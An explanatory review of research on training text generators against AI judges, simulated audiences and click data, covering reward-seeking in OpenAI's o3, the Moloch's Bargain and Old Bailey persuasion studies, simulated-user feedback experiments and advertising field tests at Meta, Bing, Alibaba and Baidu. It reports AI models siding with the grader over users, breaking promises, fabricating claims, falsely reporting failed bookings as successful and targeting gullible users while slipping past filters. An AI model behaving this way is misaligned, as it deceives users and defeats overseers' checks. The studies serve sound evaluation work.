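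A page's success also depends on what its competitors do, because a larger share of an answer for one page leaves less for the others. In *Beyond the Vacuum*, Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues at the bank Capital One (2026) argue that the best rewriting strategy changes as more sites optimize. Their system takes competing documents into account when it picks a strategy.

Evidence on actual visitors is thin. In one study that Martinez reviews, a website's visits from ChatGPT grew 5.7-fold after it optimized some pages, but visits to its untouched pages grew 3.5-fold. After adjusting for that growth, the researchers estimated that optimization multiplied visits by 1.82 (95% interval 1.31 to 2.54). They could not rule out chance when they applied a stricter check that looked for similar jumps at other times.

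### Separate judges and human samples

Defenders of AI judges can point to cases where the judge isn't part of the system it grades and agrees well with people, as in the 8% disagreement for UMBRELA. Microsoft has used language models alongside expert labellers at Bing since late 2022. According to Balog and colleagues, Microsoft chose the judge's instructions to match feedback from real searchers, and the resulting labels were substantially better than those of outside human raters. Trained assessors still check the labels regularly.

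*Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) compared 42 sets of AI relevance labels with human ones. Many of the labeling methods ranked search systems consistently but differed in how generously they scored. That difference matters mainly if a company publishes everything above a fixed score.

A judge from another model family can also reveal when training has gone wrong. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a test that grades a generator's answers every 20 training steps, once with the training judge and once with a stronger judge from a different family. If the second judge were stricter by a constant amount, the two scores would move together. If the training judge's score rises while the second judge's score falls, that suggests the generator is learning to raise its training score without improving its answers.

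Zhou's experiment gives a rough estimate of how much extra judges catch. After training, the generator's own judge rejected only 9% of wrong answers, while a panel that required approval from Qwen, Llama and Gemma models rejected 45%. Most errors still got past the panel, and training against it did not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar limit when it combined language models with classifier-like judges that give only probabilities. The two kinds tended to make the same mistakes, and passing uncertain cases from one to the other gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

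Changing the judge's procedure helped far more. When Zhou made the judge commit to its own answer before using the generator's, its acceptance of wrong answers fell from 72% to 1.2%. This works for mathematics because two answers either match or don't. A judge could read a kettle's capacity from the product data before checking the advertisement, but it can't work out the correct slogan in advance because there isn't just one.

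Having people check a sample is most useful for finding high error rates. In Zhou's case, about four in five accepted answers were wrong, so someone who checked 20 of them would expect to find about 16 errors. Small declines in quality are much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 94% to 92% acceptable texts between two rounds, a company would need to check about 2,500 texts from each round.

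Some companies already combine these safeguards. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* describes Valence, a workplace-coaching company that uses separate models to generate and score conversations and calibrates the scores against human-labelled data. The design company Canva tests its search system on synthetic documents and queries before running live experiments with users. In both cases, people check the automated evaluation method, then use it to assess most outputs without reviewing them individually.

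### Models that learn to follow the grader

These checks compare outputs, so they can miss a model that behaves well only because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. A reward-seeking model represents the process that scores it and acts on its beliefs about what that process rewards. When the grader rewards what the user wants, such a model can produce the same outputs as one that serves the user.

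The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing a model's beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader preferred one style of computer code and users preferred the opposite. A second copy received documents with the preferences swapped. The grader gap is

The difference is the rate of a style when the grader prefers it and users don't, minus the rate of that style when users prefer it and the grader doesn't.

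A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Other versions of the test replaced users with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader over users, leadership and the law more often as training went on. Its choices between the other three changed comparatively little, so a general increase in obedience is an unlikely explanation.

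A further test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then faced a task that it could complete only by using it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), gives these rates of broken promises, each from about 300 attempts:

| Training stage | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
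|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model was more honest than the other when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but far less honest when it believed the opposite. Whether it did well on an ordinary honesty test would have depended on what it thought the test rewarded.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of another model, each to please a different party: users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The test usually identified whom each version was trained to please, but the version trained to please users still slightly favored the grader on three of four coding tests. The increase in o3 was also smaller and less certain on two of the four main tests.

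The o3 run rewarded success at tasks such as coding, so it doesn't show how often a generator of advertisements or posts would become reward-seeking. A reward-seeking generator could follow rules about truthful claims as long as it believed the AI judge enforced them, then drop them once it learned that only clicks earned reward.

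## Experiments that train models on simulated audiences

The judges in those experiments were supposed to assess whether an output was correct or good, but a simulated audience only picks the output it prefers, much as customers do when they click. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes the best-known experiment on training with such an audience. El and Zou trained two small language models to win over simulated shoppers, voters and social media users. The trained models usually won more often. In most comparisons they also produced more deceptive or inflammatory text, though most increases were small in absolute terms.

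### Film characters as customers

The generators wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for Congress, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. The instructions told the generators to be persuasive but faithful to the source. For each training text:

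1. The generator, either Qwen3-8B or Llama 3.1 8B, wrote two messages, reasoning privately before each.
2. GPT-4o-mini played 20 personas. Each persona read both messages, wrote down its thoughts and chose the product it would buy, the candidate it would vote for or the post it would like.
3. The generator trained on the message that the majority chose, along with the reasoning behind it. The researchers discarded the other message.

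El and Zou call this method rejection fine-tuning. It resembles one round of the selection update applied to pairs of candidates. Their second method, text feedback, also trains the generator to predict what all 20 personas thought of the two messages, so the generator learns something about why a message won.

The personas came from a collection of film characters and included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*. In the published prompts, these characters see the two messages but not the source text. A simulated shopper could therefore notice that a pitch sounded implausible but could not check it against the product description.

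### Absolute rates and headline percentages

After training, GPT-4o checked each test message for particular kinds of harm. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged.

| Harm | Qwen, original | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, original | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation, sales | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
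| Populist language, elections | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation, elections | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Unsafe encouragement, social media | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation, social media | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

The rate rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons with the original models. In the other two, Llama's rate of social media disinformation fell, once under each training method.

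The abstract's most striking figure is a 188.6% increase in disinformation. This refers to Qwen, whose share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. That is substantially worse, but Qwen's rate after training was still lower than Llama's.

The abstract also pairs gains and harms from different training runs. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The detailed results show that the sales gain came from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from Llama with text feedback, which raised sales by 5.9%. For elections, the abstract combines results from two models. The 4.9% gain in vote share is Llama's, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation and the 12.5% rise in populist language come from a Qwen run that gained only 2.4% in vote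 share. The social media figures all come from the same run, Qwen with text feedback.

These gains are percentage points above an even split. A sales gain of 6.3 means simulated shoppers chose the trained model's pitch over the original model's 56.3% of the time. Every shopper had to buy one of the two products, so the experiment can't show whether total sales would rise.

### How much of the increase is reliable

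El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city. The gains in persuasion appeared again, but harm rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language rose in every run. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

The second set of experiments also gives an idea of how much the rates vary by chance. The original models' instructions didn't mention an audience, so their rates should have been about the same in both sets. But the original Llama's rate of social media disinformation was 7.78% in one and 5.86% in the other, a gap nearly as large as the biggest fall that followed training on the film characters. Qwen's increase is less likely to be due to chance, because text feedback brought its rate to 4.79% with both audiences,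 from baselines of 1.66% and 2.70%. The rise in its misleading sales pitches, from about 9 to at most 15 in 1,024, could easily be chance. The published standard deviations can't rule chance in or out, because they come from running GPT-4o's check three times and leave out variation between training runs.

GPT-4o's checks were also narrower than their names suggest. "Disinformation" meant any number or quantitative claim that the source did not contain, so the check would flag a true statistic from elsewhere and miss an invented quotation. One flagged post gave a bombing's death toll as 80, where the article reported at least 78. The sales check tested whether a pitch recommended, justified or minimized unfair or deceptive conduct, not whether the pitch itself was deceptive. In the paper's main example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, which may have been true, but the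 product description named no material.

People checked 100 of GPT-4o's verdicts, 20 for each question, and mostly agreed with them. But ten harmless examples per question are too few to rule out occasional false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about ten flags in 1,024 messages, as many as the original Qwen model received for misrepresentation.

The extra disinformation can explain only a small part of the gain in engagement. With text feedback, Qwen's posts won 57.5% of comparisons with the original model's, and the share flagged for disinformation was 3.1 percentage points higher. Even if each additional flagged post went from an even chance of winning to a certain win, that would explain about 1.6 of the 7.5 points above an even split. The rest must have come from other changes, perhaps in style. Llama's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation, so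 more disinformation wasn't necessary for higher engagement in that task.

El and Zou compared the trained models with the originals and with each other, but not with a model trained on randomly chosen messages. That comparison would show how much of the harm came from the audience's choices and how much from training a model on its own output.

### The test with human shoppers

El and Zou also asked people to compare pitches from the original Llama model with those from the version trained with text feedback. Thirty-eight participants passed the attention checks, and each judged about 25 of 49 pairs. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% among simulated shoppers.

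This is good evidence that some of what the model learned also appeals to people. But the reported p-value of 0.00016 is too low, because the calculation treats all 925 choices as independent. Nineteen people judged each pair of pitches, and if one pitch is clearly better, most of them will choose it. A correlation of 0.2 between answers about the same pair would reduce the test statistic from 3.8 to about 1.8, just below the usual threshold for significance.

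The participants also spent no money, and the test didn't cover elections or social media. More importantly, it couldn't show whether people reward deception, because at the trained model's misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 pitches would be misleading. The result supports the claim that persuasiveness carries over from simulated shoppers to real ones, but the evidence that harm rises with it still comes from the simulation.

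People chose the objective in these experiments and wrote the instruction to stay truthful, but nobody reviewed the messages before the generator trained on them. However, when El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task through OpenAI's service, OpenAI's system rejected the job as unsafe, though it accepted the sales and social media tasks.

### Training on simulated approval

An earlier experiment gave the generator information about the person it was talking to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama 3 model on approval from simulated users. According to the online summary *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, another model rated each reply from the user's point of view on a ten-point scale. In each round, the generator trained on the highest-scoring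 sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as bad ones, then produced the next round's conversations.

The users asked for therapy-style support, help with a booking, advice about a risky activity or answers to political questions. Although the generator started with its normal safety training, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It encouraged users to drink or steal when they seemed to want encouragement, and it agreed with extreme political opinions.

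In the booking task, the software always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Even users who aren't gullible could reward the same lie if they rate the conversation before discovering that there is no ticket.

For the therapy task, Williams and colleagues then made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval, while the others gave sensible feedback. Each conversation began with a short profile of the user, including character traits. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the generator learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect persisted when the profiles did not describe these users as gullible. An average satisfaction score would barely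 reveal the problem, and the generator scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement with users) and toxicity.

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. They gave it a general question about harm, a list of written principles or a five-point scale. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as bad examples. The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly best.

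In the therapy and political tasks, the judge detected most of the harmful replies, but the generator could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed. In the booking and risky-advice tasks, the judge often missed the problem. Filtering stopped the booking assistant from falsely reporting successful bookings, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Mixing ordinary safety data into training reduced harm even less, although it improved scores on the safety tests.

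Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated feedback doesn't represent most users, but argue that it only has to be realistic for a small minority, because the generator can learn to treat that minority differently. This is persuasive if the real system has enough information to identify those users and receives enough of their feedback. But the researchers wrote the prompts that made some simulated users reward harmful replies, so the experiment shows what a generator will do if such users exist but doesn't measure how many of a company's real users are like that.

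### A simulated jury

A close follow-up from 2026 trained models to persuade over several turns. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used 1,221 historical criminal cases from London's Old Bailey court, each with a fixed list of evidence. This made false claims easier to identify than in an open-ended advertisement. A Qwen3 model with 4 or 8 billion parameters played the prosecutor, and a larger Qwen model played a juror who reported a probability of conviction after each of three arguments. The reward was

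final probability − initial probability + 0.1 × score for correct formatting.

A juror that started at 10% and finished at 96% would therefore earn the prosecutor 0.86, plus the formatting bonus. After 100 training steps, both prosecutors achieved an average shift of 0.86 with jurors starting at 10%, up from 0.49 for the smaller prosecutor and 0.37 for the larger. Over the same period, fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Fabrication also increased when the trained models played an estate agent or a nutritionist, tasks they had not trained on.

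These increases are far larger than those in the Moloch experiments. One likely reason is that Wei and colleagues used stronger optimization, rewarding every gain in persuasion. Another is that the arguments were longer, which gave the model more chances to invent something.

A more sceptical juror made the problem worse, apparently because confident fabrications could overcome its doubt. At the end of training, the smaller prosecutor used false information in 73% of cases if it had trained against a juror starting at 50%, and in nearly all cases if the juror started at 10%.

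The researchers also compared 8,800 arguments, holding the case and instructions constant, to see which strategies were associated with a higher final probability. Misrepresentation, pressure to change one's mind and false information had some of the strongest associations. Logical argument was also associated with success, so the model could earn reward through honest persuasion too, but the reward did not favor honesty.

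Wei and colleagues then tried several remedies. Explaining the forbidden strategies and training on honest examples helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued. Teaching the model to recognize fabrications made it almost perfect at identifying them, but it still used about as many forbidden strategies as before. A direct penalty of 0.3 for each forbidden strategy worked better. Combined with written guidance and honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini, it reduced the average number of forbidden strategies by 72.1% for the smaller model and 60.5% for the larger. The prosecutors still became more persuasive, by 31.0% and 48.5%, but much less so than without the penalty. Most of the reduction was in coercive language, and distortions of the facts were harder to remove.

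The same Qwen model played the juror, counted the forbidden strategies and decided when to apply the penalty. Part of the improvement could therefore come from the trained model learning what the Qwen model misses, as the booking assistant learned what its filter missed.

Some false claims appear even without training on an audience. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), AI traders competed in simulated businesses and emailed one another. A classifier judged 12.6% of their 2,583 emails to be misaligned, mostly for false factual claims, although the researchers had done nothing to provoke misaligned behavior. A company that finds deception in a trained sales model therefore needs to know how often the same model deceived customers before training.

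### Clicks supplied by a model

A simulated audience could also give advertising systems cheap training data. *LLM-Auction* describes a system from Alibaba's shopping platforms, Taobao and Tmall, that inserts advertisements into chatbot answers. One copy of Qwen3-4B writes the answers, and another simulates which advertisements users click. A separate reward model is trained on those clicks, and the answering model is trained on the reward model's predictions combined with the advertisers' bids. The simulated click-through rate rose from 44% to 76% with this method, and reached 92% when the answering model was trained directly on the simulated clicks.

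Both figures are far above what online advertisements normally achieve, so they are useful only for comparing systems within the simulation. The simulated users were also instructed to be more likely to click on advertisements that fitted naturally into the answer and to reject ones that interrupted it. It is therefore unsurprising that the trained system fitted its advertisements into the text more smoothly.

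Three of the company's professional annotators checked the simulator on 703 advertisements in 200 answers. They saw the same user profile, question and answer as the model, and judged whether that user would click each advertisement. All three agreed on 95.3% of the advertisements. Qwen3-4B agreed with their majority on 75.3%, compared with about 52% expected by chance at the same overall click rates. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better, with 79.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.54.

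This is respectable agreement for a simulator, but the annotators were guessing what an invented user would do. Their agreement shows that they share an idea of which clicks are reasonable, but real customers may click differently. The sample also came from a mixture of models, so it doesn't show whether agreement holds for answers from a generator trained against the simulator. Those answers are the most likely to have features that Qwen3-4B overrates. To detect this, researchers would need people to judge answers from before and after training, then check whether human clicks rise along with simulated ones.

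*LLM-Auction* also reports gains when the larger Qwen3-14B simulates the users. The version that learns directly from the simulated user raised revenue per question from 51.6 to 153.0, compared with 70.4 to 223.3 when the smaller model simulated the users. The method evidently isn't limited to one simulator, but both simulators belong to the same model family and could share the same mistakes.

### Whether simulated users are more credulous than people

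If language models are easier to fool than people, these experiments exaggerate the reward for deception. El and Zou raise this possibility, noting that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize invented information. The results of direct comparisons between simulated and real users are more complicated.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. The study paired each of 3,016 successful replies with an unsuccessful one from the same discussion. Eight language models played the original poster and judged each reply. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o-mini, the model behind El and Zou's simulated audience, agreed least with people, with a kappa of 0.079. It more often rejected a reply that had persuaded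 the real person than accepted one that hadn't. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a strong bias in the opposite direction.

El and Zou's personas had to choose one of two messages, so GPT-4o-mini's general resistance to persuasion would affect both messages and largely cancel out. It therefore doesn't make the Moloch results conservative. The features that tip the choice matter more. Chen and colleagues found that the models gave more weight than people did to signals of credibility and less to emotional appeals. The models also preferred replies that stayed close to the original post, while people responded better to replies that introduced new material. A generator trained on such an audience might learn to sound more authoritative than real customers would prefer.

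Experiments with people gave a similar result on credibility. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had GPT-5 argue with volunteers who reported their belief after every message. Appeals to authority were associated with slightly less persuasion, both among 32 of these volunteers and in an earlier collection of 750 conversations. About half the people whose beliefs the researchers tracked in detail hardly changed them.

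Moore and colleagues then compared an ordinary language model playing a person with a simulated listener that kept an explicit network of related beliefs and updated it after each argument. Facing a persuader the researchers call naive, the ordinary model moved 0.076 towards the persuader's position on a 0-to-1 scale, while the structured listener moved 0.069 away from it. The choice of listener also changed which of several leading AI models ranked most persuasive. Training against the wrong listener could therefore reward the wrong strategy. The structured listener also looked much more human in a blind rating, but the rater was a language model.

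At least one simulator is less likely than people to accept factual errors. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compares real and simulated user replies in real chatbot conversations, after the assistant had challenged or endorsed the user's opinion. Real users objected after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. One GPT-based simulator objected after 27.1% of both. Its objections depended mostly on whether the assistant was right. After mistaken endorsements, it objected 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users.

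Training against that simulator would heavily penalize a chatbot for flattering users' mistakes, but real users would seldom object. The simulation would therefore understate the danger of sycophancy, the fault OpenAI found in a ChatGPT update in April 2025. Three other simulators that Huang tested, one based on GPT and two on Claude, responded to challenges and endorsements much as real users did, so not all simulators have this problem.

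A simulated audience's credulity also matters less when people couldn't have noticed the deception either. A careful human shopper could no more tell from a pitch whether a watch case is silicone than Dorothy could, and a careful traveller can't see a hidden booking error. Simulated audiences are probably most misleading where people can check a claim or know the subject, and least where people can discover the falsehood only after they click.

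El and Zou point out that shoppers may increasingly be AI models acting for people. The simulated customers would then resemble the real ones, and the models' preferences would affect sales directly. Laurito and colleagues found that models strongly preferred AI-written product descriptions and people did not, which suggests that sellers would write differently for AI shoppers. An AI shopper could also look up the manufacturer's specifications before choosing, which none of El and Zou's personas could do.

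## Field experiments with advertising text

Microsoft, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu have used their advertising platforms to train text generators on real customers' behaviour and test them on other real customers, and have published the results. The trained generators drew more clicks or sales, usually by a few per cent. Whether the ads' claims stayed accurate depended on what else the company rewarded. Most of the tests measured nothing after the click or purchase.

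### AdLlama's training data and objective

Meta's Text Generation tool, which suggests variations on an advertiser's own text, at first used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that imitated a curated set of advertisements. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* describes how Meta's researchers trained an improved version of this model, called AdLlama, on click-through rates.

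The click data came from an older tool that lets advertisers enter several texts for one advertisement while the image, title and targeting stay the same. The researchers paired texts that had at least 2,000 showings each and marked the one with the higher click-through rate as the winner. This gave them about 7 million pairs of human-written texts. The reward model they trained on these pairs picked the winner in about 57% of new pairs.

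Errors in the labels probably explain part of that low figure. If one text has a true click-through rate of 3.3% and the other 3.0%, the better text would get more clicks only about 71% of the time with 2,000 showings each. The older tool also optimizes delivery while it runs, so part of the difference in clicks may come from who saw each text, although the researchers attribute it to the text alone.

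Training then maximized the reward model's score minus the usual KL penalty and a length penalty of α × the number of tokens. The researchers added the length penalty because the model tended to write texts that were too long without it. If α were 0.01, for example, 50 extra tokens would lower the score by half a point. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the longer text would need a predicted 62% chance of beating the shorter one to offset that penalty.

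Even with both penalties, training for too long made the texts irrelevant or repetitive while the reward kept rising, which the researchers recognized as overoptimization. To decide which saved version of the model to release, they used a second reward model trained on a different part of the data and a small set of human preference labels. The second reward model could catch errors specific to the first, but it was trained on the same kind of clicks, so only the human labels could catch faults that attract clicks.

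### The 2024 test on Facebook

From February 16 to April 25, 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to either AdLlama or the imitation model. The advertisers created about 640,000 variations. After adjustment for past performance and other characteristics, the click-through rate was 6.7% higher for advertisers with AdLlama (p = 0.03). That is an increase from about 3.1% to 3.3%, or 20 extra clicks per 10,000 showings.

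The test is good evidence that AdLlama increased clicks, but the size of the increase is uncertain. The published standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.7% to 13%. Without the adjustment, the click-through rates were 3.04% and 3.44%, a relative difference of 13%. The adjusted figure is probably the better guide, because advertisers vary so much in size that a few large ones can move the totals.

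Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, an average of 19.9 against 16.8, although they did not create more advertisements. Meta's researchers interpret this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The additional variations are also a second possible reason for the extra clicks. Meta's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, so an advertiser who supplies more of them may get more clicks even if the average text is no better. The test measured the effect of having AdLlama in the tool, which includes any such benefit.

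The effect for AI-written texts alone may have been larger than 6.7%. The researchers counted all new advertisements that sought an immediate response, such as a click or purchase, and advertisers could ignore the tool's suggestions. Any advertisements without AI text would have reduced the difference between the groups.

### Clicks as ratings by thousands of people

Meta's researchers present their method as an extension of reinforcement learning from human feedback. They argue that "thousands of humans" in effect rate each text, because everyone who sees it either clicks or doesn't. Individual annotators give noisier ratings, and their preferences may not match the advertiser's goals.

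The argument is convincing for predicting clicks but much weaker as a claim about quality. A text shown 2,000 times with a click-through rate of 3% gets 60 clicks, and many of the other 1,940 viewers may not have read it. If an unfounded promise attracts clicks, a larger audience only makes its advantage clearer, whereas one annotator could reject it by checking the product page. The researchers themselves call clicks a proxy for purchases, which were too rare and noisy to use.

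People as well as click data shaped the ads. Advertisers wrote the original texts, and a variation could run only after an advertiser selected it. They could select up to five and edit them before they ran. Labellers helped choose which version of the model to use, and contractors wrote some of the imitation model's training examples.

The experiment was also not yet a loop, because the researchers trained the reward model in a single round on old, human-written advertisements and did not use the clicks on AdLlama's texts for further training. They propose repeated rounds as a next step, which would let the model try new styles and adapt to trends. They also propose weighting a text's click-through rate by the chance that advertisers would select it, which would add advertisers' judgment to the reward, though only as another predicted rate.

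### Unsupported claims in an earlier experiment at Bing

The AdLlama test did not measure whether the texts were true. An earlier experiment at Microsoft's search engine Bing suggests that this omission can matter a great deal when clicks are the main reward. A 2019 forerunner of that experiment used clicks to train a neural network to write search advertisements, but people rated more than 15% of its output as nonsensical, broken or bad. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcing Pretrained Models for Generating Attractive Text Advertisements*, started from a stronger language model, fine-tuned it on about 6 million human-written advertisements, and then trained it to score well on a model that predicted clicks.

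The researchers expected this to encourage attractive but false promises such as free shipping, so they added a penalty for certain phrases. They calculated which common words and word pairs raised the predicted click rate most, then inspected these by hand. The final list included "free ship", "lowest price", "best" and any word containing a number. The generator lost reward for using any of these that did not appear on the advertiser's page. For milder words, such as "official" and "luxury", appearing in the advertiser's own text was also enough to avoid the penalty.

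| Generator | Predicted click rate, without / with the user's search | Advertisements that broke a phrase rule, without / with the search |
|---|---|---|
| Before click training | 0.290 / 0.376 | 7.4% / 14.0% |
| Click training, no phrase penalty | 0.357 / 0.558 | 84.0% / 89.2% |
| Click training with phrase penalty | 0.312 / 0.419 | 0.5% / 4.2% |

These click rates are useful only for comparison with each other. They are far above real click rates because the click model's training data contained one clicked advertisement for every two unclicked ones.

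Without the penalty, almost every advertisement contained a word like "official" or "free". Some of these claims may have been true, since a page can belong to an official shop without using the word, but the generator had learned to make them with little regard to the page. The penalty removed nearly all the violations, along with between two-thirds and three-quarters of the increase in predicted clicks. Much of what the generator had learned from the click model was therefore to use phrases on the list.

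A phrase list can miss a promise worded differently, such as "we pay the postage", so Wang and colleagues asked trained judges to compare 1,000 advertisements from each of several generators with the advertisers' pages. When the generators did not see the user's search, the judges rated 93.4% of the advertisements accurate before click training and 94.8% after click training with the penalty. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that this training had made the advertisements less accurate. The judges did not rate the version trained without the penalty.

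The team then added the new advertisements to the pool from which Bing chose the ad with the highest predicted click rate. Over nearly nine days, clicks per page of search results rose by 1.31% and revenue by 1.68%. People had chosen the forbidden phrases and checked samples, so they could correct a whole class of errors without approving each text.

### Noisy winners at Alibaba

A later experiment at Alibaba shows more clearly what training on clicks adds to competent writing. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* compared AI-written product titles with human-written ones for the same products. Titles from a Qwen model with a simple prompt had a click-through rate 9.83% lower than the human titles. Imitating successful titles reduced the gap to 0.6%, and training on live results raised the rate to 4.76% above that of the human titles.

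To collect those results, the researchers generated five titles for each of 200,000 products and tested them against the human titles for two weeks. Any AI title that beat the human one became the winner of a training pair. But when five titles compete and each is shown only a few times, one can easily win by luck. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained on products with at most 100 views picked the winner in only 52.3% of pairs. Training on products with more than 500 views gave 57.6%, close to AdLlama's figure.

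To account for chance, the researchers ran an identical copy of the test on separate traffic. They gave a pair full confidence weight if the AI title won both times and half otherwise. They also gave larger wins more weight. Standard training on the same data had produced a 3.48% lead over the human titles. The confidence weights raised this lead to 3.79%, and both kinds of weight together raised it to 4.76%.

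The gain was smaller when Alibaba used the method across its full traffic. The new titles' click-through rate was 1.11% above that of the human-written titles, whereas the rate for candidates from before click training had been 0.46% below it. The products and placements may have differed from those in the two-week test, but 1.11% is a better guide to the company's gain in regular use. The researchers did not report whether the winning titles described the products more accurately or less.

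### RELATE and its four rewards

Baidu's system for search advertisements comes closest to the pure pipeline. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RELATE*, trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters to write texts that match both a user's search and an advertiser's product or service. They combined four kinds of reward:

- Structural quality covers length and format.
- The conversion reward is the predicted click-through conversion rate (CTCVR).
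- The diversity reward subtracts points for phrases that the generator uses too often.
- Semantic quality covers relevance, factual correctness and the risk of misleading or non-compliant claims, with a language model as judge.

For each search, the generator writes five texts, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Most of the reward applies to the whole text, but in the final version the penalties for overused phrases and blacklisted words apply only to the words that caused them. Training can therefore make a stale phrase less likely without penalising the rest of a good advertisement.

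The researchers chose these rewards, and Baidu keeps a list of forbidden words, but Wang and colleagues describe no step at which an advertiser or employee approves each text. Software checks whether the texts comply with advertising rules. People therefore influence the texts mainly through the objective and the earlier examples, whereas an advertiser had to select every AdLlama text.

### The effect of each reward

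To see what each reward contributed, the researchers trained five versions, each adding one element to the previous one, and compared them after 150 steps. The conversion column shows predicted percentages, so 0.450 means 450 conversions per 100,000 showings.

| Rewards used | Structural quality | Predicted CTCVR (%) | Diversity | Semantic quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure only | 0.937 | 0.128 | 0.478 | 0.881 |
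| + conversions | 0.834 | 0.450 | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| + diversity | 0.824 | 0.320 | 0.894 | 0.621 |
| + semantic quality | 0.812 | 0.184 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| + penalties on individual words (RELATE) | 0.815 | 0.203 | 0.965 | 0.939 |

Adding the conversion reward multiplied predicted conversions by 3.5 but reduced semantic quality by a quarter and diversity by more than half. The loss of diversity fits the theory of repeated selection.

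In the next version, a diversity reward restored variety, but semantic quality fell slightly further, from 0.658 to 0.621. It recovered only in the version after that, when the researchers rewarded it directly. A company that measured only diversity would have concluded that the problem was solved while the texts were still inaccurate, irrelevant or risky by the judge's standards.

The later rewards also brought predicted conversions down to about 0.2%. The finished system kept less than a quarter of the increase that the conversion reward had produced on its own. Much of that increase may never have been real. The generator may have produced odd texts that the predictor overrated, and the AI judge may have removed them. In that case, the quality rewards reduced actual sales only slightly. Alternatively, misleading or repetitive texts may really sell more, which would give a company a financial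 reason to weaken the judge.

Only a live test of the version without quality rewards could separate these explanations, and the researchers did not report one. The table also captures only one moment in training. Wang and colleagues describe the later versions as improving more slowly on conversions, so some of the difference might have shrunk with more training steps. The models that supplied the rewards also appear to have produced the scores, which would make the evaluation partly circular. The small improvements in the last row could easily be due to chance.

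### RELATE's live results

In live traffic, RELATE raised the click-through conversion rate by 9.19% over Baidu's previous production model. But ordinary fine-tuning on successful advertisements, followed by filtering, had already raised it by 5.25%. If the two figures are comparable, reinforcement learning with the four rewards raised the rate by a further 3.7% or so. Wang and colleagues call the improvement statistically significant but don't report a confidence interval or how long the test ran.

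RELATE's texts also passed the automated compliance check more often (94%) than those of the fine-tuned model (83%) or the old one (73%). The training rewarded compliance, among other things, so this shows that the rewards worked as intended, though the check can only detect violations that its rules cover.

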